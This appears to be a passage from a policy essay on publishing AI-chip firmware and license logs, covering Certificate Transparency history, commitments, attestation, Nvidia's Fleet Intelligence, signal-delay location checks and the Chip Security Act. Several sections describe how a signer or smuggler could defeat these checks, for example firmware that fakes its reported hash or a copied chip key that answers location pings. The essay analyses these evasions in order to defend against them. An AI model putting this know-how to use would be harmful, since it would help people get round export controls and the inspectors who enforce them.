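The signer could also publish a commitment at once and open it a year or two later. Ayer notes in *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate* that some website names need to stay secret only until a certain date, such as a product launch. Example Cloud's spare capacity in 2027 would interest few people in 2029. During the delay, the signer cannot alter the entry, but outsiders cannot read it, so a smuggled chip could run the whole time. Some facts, such as the location of a military data center, stay sensitive much longer, and nobody can withdraw an entry once others have copied it.

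The signer could also publish only totals, such as the number of different chips licensed in each country each month. If a chipmaker had sold 50,000 chips in a country and the signer had licensed 52,000, someone should find out why. But 2,000 smuggled chips among a million would be only 0.2 percent, which could easily be less than the normal variation in how many chips are running. And if a country has just one large buyer, its total would show roughly how many chips that buyer has licensed.

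Outsiders can check the signer's addition instead of trusting it if the signer uses Pedersen commitments, which Eskandarian and colleagues suggest for their proof about missing certificates. To commit to a number m, the signer picks a random number r and publishes g^m × h^r, where g and h are public. Multiplying the commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers.

In a toy version, g is 2, h is 3, and the signer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. Three licenses have allowances of 10, 10 and 5 and random numbers 3, 8 and 4, which gives the commitments 75, 45 and 67. The product of these commitments leaves a remainder of 87. The signer announces that the allowances add up to 25 and the random numbers to 15, and anyone can confirm that 2^25 × 3^15 also leaves 87 without learning any customer's allowance. The signer would also need to prove that no allowance is negative,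 because otherwise it could offset an improper license with a fictitious one that has a negative allowance.

Finally, the signer could open the full log only to named governments or inspectors and show the public only commitments. This option allows the most checking, and because the commitments are public, the signer cannot show different contents to different inspectors. But the public has to trust those inspectors, and each government that reads the log learns about other countries' companies. Limiting each government to its own companies would fix that, but a smuggler could then register in the country whose government is least likely to look.

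### What became of hidden names on the web

The people who run Certificate Transparency argued for several years about hiding domain names. From April 2014, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, included a method for doing so in its drafts for version 2 of the system, according to its *State of Redaction*. A certificate authority could replace the front part of a name with a question mark, so that secret.example.com appeared as ?.example.com.

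*Policy Discussion* (Sleevi, March 2016) set out the options for Chrome. Sleevi ruled out letting sites hide unlimited parts of a name, because an entry like "*.?.com" would give monitors no useful information. Even "?.example.com" worried some website operators, since it could stand for the main website or a test server, which different teams might be responsible for. One option was therefore to keep one more part of the name visible.

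It was harder to help an owner that found a hidden entry it did not recognize, because the owner would need to see the full name. If the CA needs the applicant's permission to reveal the name, an attacker who applied for the certificate will refuse. Without that requirement, the CA needs a reliable way to decide who is entitled to see it. A chip signer would face the same problem whenever a company found a hidden license under its name.

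That May, Sleevi (2016) announced in *Name Redaction* that Chrome would not accept hidden names until someone had dealt with these concerns. Symantec offered them to its customers anyway, using a separate log called Deneb, and Chrome 53 rejected the resulting certificates. Ayer found that Chase Bank and United Airlines had hidden the names of public websites, which was pointless, and that Amazon, FedEx and Siemens had probably done so too. If hiding is optional, many chip buyers will probably choose it whether they need it or not.

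The IETF moved the method into a separate draft, *Certificate Transparency*, which Stradling and Messeri (2017) last revised in January 2017 and which expired that July. Eskandarian and colleagues had proposed their commitments to the same working group that March, but their design seems never to have been used. In 2021 the IETF's steering group approved version 2 as an experimental standard, with hidden names still left to another document (IESG, *Document Action*, 2021). Treitz and Künnemann know of no software that has adopted version 2.

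Since then, the rules have become stricter. From 2018, AWS let customers keep certificates out of the logs, though this caused error messages in Chrome. AWS ended this option on June 1, 2026, according to its *Document history*. DigiCert, a large CA, explains that from June 15, Chrome's rules require CAs to log every website certificate, including those not meant for browsers. In July, AWS advised some customers to keep confidential information out of their domain names.

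Website owners can follow that advice, or use a wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain without listing them. Chip buyers have no equally easy option. A company could spread its chips among subsidiaries with meaningless names, but smugglers do the same, so a regulator would have good reason to forbid it.

### Who can recognize an improper license

One of the assumptions in the IETF discussion was that only a domain's registrant knows whether a certificate for it should exist. A license often has no such person:

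| Improper license | Who might recognize it |
|---|---|
| For an honest company's chip, without its request | The company |
| For a stolen chip | The company that lost it |
| For a chip the regulator believes to be scrap | The last honest owner, if it still checks |
| In the name of a real hospital network | The hospital network, if it can search by name |
| In the name of a new shell company | Nobody with a reason to report it |

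In the first four cases, the customer must be able to find its own entries, but the list does not have to be public. The hospital network would have to be able to search by name as well as by chip ID, because it does not know about the chips.

A shell company that obtained licenses by deceit will not report itself. If the log shows customers' names in plain text, a journalist or competitor might wonder why an unknown firm with no website has 500 AI chips. Hiding the names removes this check, though it is hard to say how useful the check would be.

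Somebody therefore has to investigate the facts behind the license. Petrie expects that smugglers would have to file false applications, and suggests random inspections. The regulator could then stop licensing any chips found missing. Similarly, in Chandra and colleagues' scheme for AI agents, hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computation it used, but deciding whether it did harm takes an audit or something like a court. People could challenge such a finding and appeal to a slower, more trusted process, a right that a chip customer accused of being a front for smugglers would also want.

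Insiders may know more than any inspector. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list six ways for states to check on one another's use of AI chips, including whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and intelligence work. These three need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small shell company may have only two or three employees, which leaves few potential whistleblowers.

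A hidden log would still help an auditor, because it would fix the list of licenses before the audit begins. The auditor could choose entries by public lottery and require the signer to open them. If the signer refused, or produced a license that did not match its commitment, the auditor would have evidence of a problem without knowing anything about the customer.

Drawing licenses at random is inefficient, though. If a shell company has 500 of a million licensed chips, the auditor would need to investigate about 6,000 licenses to have a 95 percent chance of including one of the company's. Drawing customers instead would be better. Petrie notes that large companies own most AI chips, so there may be only a few thousand customers, and an auditor might be able to visit every new one.

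### China's questions about the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company sells in China. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" because it was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. TRT World (2025) reported the regulator's statement that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for both. The regulator also mentioned calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that Nvidia was to submit "relevant proof materials".

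Nvidia denied having any backdoor that would let someone control its chips remotely. In August, its chief security officer wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors."

The best argument for publishing firmware is that a company can't easily prove its chip has no backdoor, and a buyer who distrusts the company has little reason to accept its word. If the H20 had refused all unlogged firmware, a Chinese laboratory could have obtained every file the chip would accept, looked for tracking or shutdown functions, and confirmed that Chinese customers had received the same files as everyone else. Nvidia would then have had evidence to submit along with its statement.

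Such evidence would not rule out a shutdown function that a designer had hidden in the chip's circuits, which a firmware log does not cover. The Chinese authorities may also have had motives that no evidence could address, such as steering buyers toward Chinese chips. There is no sign that they would have accepted a log as an answer.

Licensing makes reassurance harder still, because a chip that stops without a license has a kill switch by design. NVIDIA objects to controls that could disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. With a log, users would know about a shutdown, but they still would not have consented to it. The log could reassure foreign buyers that they were being treated the same as others, as long as it also covered refusals, which produce no signed license. The signer could log every application on arrival and give the applicant a signed receipt. If no answer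 appeared in the log within, say, two weeks, the applicant could use the receipt to prove that the signer had not responded.

### Objections to publication

Commercial secrecy is the most common objection, and cryptographic commitments largely answer it by hiding license details from rivals. The signer still sees every license in full, however, and a Chinese or Indian cloud company may worry less about its competitors than about a US regulator that knows where its chips are and how much it uses them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that chip mechanisms could increase government surveillance and expose trade secrets, and they call for rules on who may see the information and act on it.

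The signer could collect less information about buyers. An agency in the buyer's country could check the customer and pass on only the chip IDs. The signer would then depend on that agency's honesty, much as Symantec depended on CrossCert's.

Publishing firmware helps attackers find flaws, as security officials may object, but it also helps defenders, and AI models have made the search quicker for both. A chipmaker could publish only the hashes and let foreign specialists examine the files in a closed laboratory. License records that showed where the chips are would clearly help a saboteur. In the similar argument over server names, Mozilla records the reply that such names leak in other ways, so hiding them protects less than it seems to. The same is partly true of large data centers, which are visible from space, but not of a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building.

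The objection from intelligence agencies will be the hardest to overcome. A government may insist on keeping its military's chips out of any log that foreigners can read, even if the entries are only commitments. An insider who wanted to hide an improper license would then mark it as military. If the government allowed hidden entries for military licenses, outsiders could at least count them, and an inspector with the right clearance could open a sample. Foreign governments would learn roughly how many military chips there were, but some states might accept this in exchange for the same information about their rivals.

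## Checking the chips in the field

The best place to look for firmware that a signer or thief has kept out of the log is on the chips that run it. Nvidia offers a system that checks chips in use, and Congress is considering a bill that would require some kind of check on exported chips. Neither would reveal much about what a signer has signed, because both are meant mainly to show where chips are.

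### Comparing a chip's report with the log

Suppose an outside checker wants to know whether a chip at Example Cloud is running published firmware. The signer's log contains the same four toy hashes as before: 17, 42, 58 and 91.

1. When the chip starts, it hashes its firmware and stores the result.
2. The checker sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip replies with an attestation containing its ID, the stored hash and the random number, signed with its own private key. The owner can't substitute last month's report, because that would contain a different random number.
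4. The checker confirms the signature with the chip's public key, then looks for the hash in a copy of the log whose root the witnesses have countersigned.

If the chip reports 58, it is running v3, which the signer published. If it reports 36, it is running firmware that is not in the log, and the checker should ask the owner for the firmware file. A valid signature on that file means someone with the private key signed it without publishing it. If the file has no valid signature, the chip probably has a flaw that lets it accept unsigned code.

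In Petrie's 2024 design, the attestation also covers the licenses a chip has used, so the checker could look those up too. If the license log contained only salted hashes, the owner would have to supply the salts.

| The chip's answer | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A logged hash, latest version | Published firmware | None |
| A logged hash, old version | The owner has not updated, or has gone back | Ask for an update |
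| A hash that is not in the log | An unpublished signature, or a flaw in the chip | Get the file and check its signature |
| A license that is not in the log | A stolen license key, or a license the signer hid | Get the license and check its signature |
| No answer | A fault, a missing chip or an uncooperative owner | Send an inspector |

Some mismatches would have harmless causes. A real chip has separate firmware for different parts, along with settings that vary between servers, so the signer would have to publish an expected value for each. The chip may also hash a file without its signature, which is another reason for the log to record one hash with the signature and one without.

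Like key pinning, the comparison works best for owners who want it, and a smuggler might refuse to take part.

### When the firmware writes its own report

These checks assume that the chip accurately reports which firmware it is running. But if the firmware generates the report, whoever signs the firmware can decide what the report contains.

Suppose the chipmaker signs the improper file, whose hash is 36, and the file includes an instruction to report 58 whenever anyone asks for the hash. The chip signs the false report with its genuine key. The random number is correct, and 58 is in the log, so the checker finds nothing wrong. A thief with a copy of the firmware key could do the same.

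A separate security processor could measure the main firmware, which would then have no control over the report. However, the security processor has its own firmware, which the chipmaker normally signs too. Adding another processor to measure the security processor would leave the same problem, unless the chain includes a component that the signer cannot change.

### Measuring a chip without relying on its firmware

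That component could be the chip's fixed startup program. Before running any firmware, it would write the firmware's hash into a register (a small piece of memory) that then stays locked until the next restart. A signing circuit would copy the register into every attestation. The firmware could request an attestation but could not set the hash in it, so the improper file would have to appear as 36.

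The extra circuits would probably be small, but the chipmaker could add them only to new chips, and nobody could repair a mistake in them after the sale. They would also measure only the first piece of firmware, so each piece would have to measure the next before starting it. The stored hash would not change if an attacker took over the chip while it was running. Outsiders would still need evidence that the chipmaker had built the circuits as described. A laboratory could open a few chips and compare them with the design, but this would destroy processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

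A chipmaker could also write false reports without using the chips if it kept copies of their attestation keys from the factory. To prevent this, each chip could generate its own key, and an outside body could record the public half during production. This would require trusted staff or equipment on every production line. The firmware could still report false hashes, because the key would sign whatever the firmware gave it.

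A security chip from another company could make its own measurement by hashing the firmware as it passed from storage to the processor. Apple's demand for attestation from two vendors follows similar reasoning. Every circuit board would need this extra chip, and the chipmaker would have to let a supplier monitor its firmware as it loaded. The security chip could hash encrypted firmware without reading it, as long as the log listed the hash of the encrypted file, but it could not measure code already inside the processor.

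Outsiders could also skip the attestation and read the firmware themselves. They would choose chips at random, attach a reader to the memory that stores the firmware, and hash the contents. By the earlier formula, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance of including a bad chip if one in a thousand is bad. If two inspectors could read 20 chips a day, they would need 150 days. If each chip were out of service for a day and normally rented for $3 an hour, the owners would lose $216,000. Servers often hold eight chips, so the loss could reach $1.7 million if the other seven had to stop too. (These rates are only illustrative.)

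The sample could be much smaller if the signer had targeted one company. If every chip in Example Cloud's data center had the improper firmware, inspectors could find it by reading the firmware on just one. The company would also have a strong reason to cooperate. Buying chips anonymously on the open market would be even cheaper, but it would find only firmware that the signer had sent to everyone.

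### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's system for monitoring chips in data centers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that the system covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, the processors it sells for AI. It also announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use the system. Neoclouds are companies that rent out GPU capacity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). A single very large data center can hold 100,000 chips, so the system probably covers only a small share of the chips in use.

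The customer installs a program on each server. It records power use, temperature, workload, memory errors and software versions, then sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects, and says the program cannot change a server's settings.

The system also checks firmware, daily or on request. The program gets signed measurements from the chip and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, though Fleet Intelligence can still monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

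How the system determines location is less clear. Before the system's release, TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that it would estimate a chip's country partly from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. But in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, customers assign their machines to "compute zones" such as a data center, a state or a country, and the guide does not describe measuring signal delay. If the zones were the only evidence, a smuggler could label a server in Shenzhen as Malaysian. The export program may well use something stronger, since Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify where their products are.

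Customers see the results on a dashboard and can download reports. Nvidia hosts the data for a year by default. According to Stanciuc, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, also uses the records in its audits. Nvidia's announcement gives no role to the public or to foreign governments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, if the data showed chips in China, Nvidia could not use the tool to switch them off but could probably work out how they got there.

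The new requirement would miss a smuggler who buys chips through a shell company that is not a neocloud. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Fleet Intelligence is a weak check on Nvidia's own signing, because Nvidia signs the firmware, chooses the reference values and compares the two. A pass is good evidence that no owner or intruder has altered the firmware. But if Nvidia signed a secret release and created reference values for it, that release could pass every day without any false report from the chip. There is no sign that Nvidia has done this. Using another company's service does not necessarily help. Intel describes a combined system that includes its own verification service, but Nvidia's service still checks the Nvidia chip against values that Nvidia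 stores.

### Measuring location by signal delay

A stronger location check times a chip's replies to "landmark servers" at known places. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometers away.

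A slow reply is much less informative. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometers away, or next door on a congested network. The checker therefore needs servers fairly close to the chips. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared several ways of verifying a chip's location. It judged them on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favored a central system of location signals, or pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Pings cost less than inspections and are easier to extend to more chips. CSET also rated them more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in for examination.

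CSET concluded that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial" and that the system would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also found significant shortcomings that it thought had received too little attention. It recommended letting companies try different methods before BIS settled on any, and making one organization responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales.

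CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. For the same reason, a chipmaker should not be the only judge of whether its chips are running the firmware it should have signed.

Location checks depend on the firmware. If improper firmware could copy a chip's private key to a computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer could answer the pings while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The checker would see a quick reply with a valid signature. A regulator that relied on pings would therefore also be relying on the firmware signer, but it could learn nothing from a correct location about what that signer had signed.

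### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require US companies to use a check of this kind on the advanced chips they export. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce would need to choose only one of the options, which include periodic on-site audits or inventories, company attestations and ping-based location signals.

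A draft of this bill published by the House Rules Committee refers to periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the United States. This kind of company attestation is a statement by people, like the management assertion in a WebTrust audit. Unlike a chip's attestation, it need not involve any measurement of the chip.

The version of the bill introduced in the Senate, as published by the U.S. Congress, also covers credible information that someone has moved a chip, diverted it to another user or tried to deceive its location check. The committee's version would give Commerce a year to write a rule on reporting chips whose location the mechanism fails to confirm. It would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman thinks the bill should require this record. The record would also provide the complete list of chips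 that random sampling needs.

Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to decide whether to require any. If the bill became law in December 2026, a requirement might not come until the end of 2030.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the congressman who introduced the bill. Supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).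 The group presumably included the Chip Security Act, but Congress had not yet settled the matter.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

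Both accounts could be true. Engineers may be confident that they can build a location check long before anyone has shown that it works on networks worldwide or against an owner who wants to defeat it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. It also objects that trade associations want proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it harder to argue that no check is feasible, but it does not settle CSET's doubts about how well such checks would work.

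Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, and had earlier told Reuters about a plan to keep chips without proper export licenses from starting up. Depending on the details, such a law could create a signer for chip licenses, and a location check would not show whether that signer was granting licenses properly.

### Scheduled and unannounced inspections

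The committee's version of the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits, a term that allows random visits but does not require them. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise owners can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits alongside scheduled ones for the same reason. Rehman has no legal experience and says the post is not deeply researched, but this argument does not depend on legal details.

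Surprise matters even more when inspectors check firmware than when they count chips. Moving 2,000 chips out of a building would take trucks and probably several days, so an inspector who gave a few hours' notice could still count them. Reinstalling approved firmware might take only a few minutes, so a smuggler could do it before the inspector reached the front door and switch back after the visit.

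A checker could request remote attestation without warning. It could send the random number at any time and require an answer within seconds, before the owner had time to restart the chip with other firmware. Some honest owners would have chips that were switched off or under repair, so the checker would have to allow for missed replies and follow them up.

Unannounced visits would still leave long delays if inspectors chose sites at random. If they visited 5 percent of sites each month, they would have a 46 percent chance of reaching any particular site within a year. They could do better by first visiting sites where chips had stopped responding or had returned odd results.

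Owners have some good reasons to want advance notice of an inspection. Data centers hold customers' confidential information, and staff need time to move work off a server before anyone opens it. A foreign government may refuse to let American officials arrive unannounced. A full inventory is probably easier to schedule in advance, since it takes days and the chips are hard to hide. But an inspector checking firmware would learn more from a few chips picked on arrival than from a thorough examination the owner had prepared for.

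### Adding a check on the signer

Fleet Intelligence already collects signed firmware measurements from newer chips every day. These could serve as a check on Nvidia's signing only if Nvidia first published the reference values for every release in a witnessed log, including old releases that chips still accept. Nvidia could then not create reference values for a secret release without exposing that release.

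An outside checker would also need the signed measurements, since a pass or fail result shows only Nvidia's verdict. The monitoring program's source code is public, so a willing customer could probably save the measurements and send them to the checker. The checker would still need an independent source for the chips' public keys and evidence that fixed circuits had made the measurements.

Congress could add similar requirements to the Chip Security Act. The committee's version defines its mechanisms by whether they detect diversion. Running firmware that appears in no log might count as evidence of tampering, but the passages Rehman quotes do not require chipmakers to publish what they sign. An amendment could require a firmware log and let a certified third party compare it with attestations. But if the US government had ordered an improper signature, sending the results only to BIS would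 be useless, so foreign buyers or their governments would have to receive them too.

Inspectors who visit a data center to count chips could also read the firmware from a few of them. They would need more time and equipment, and the owner's permission to open some servers. The check would also work on older chips that Fleet Intelligence cannot attest, provided the inspectors could read the stored firmware directly.
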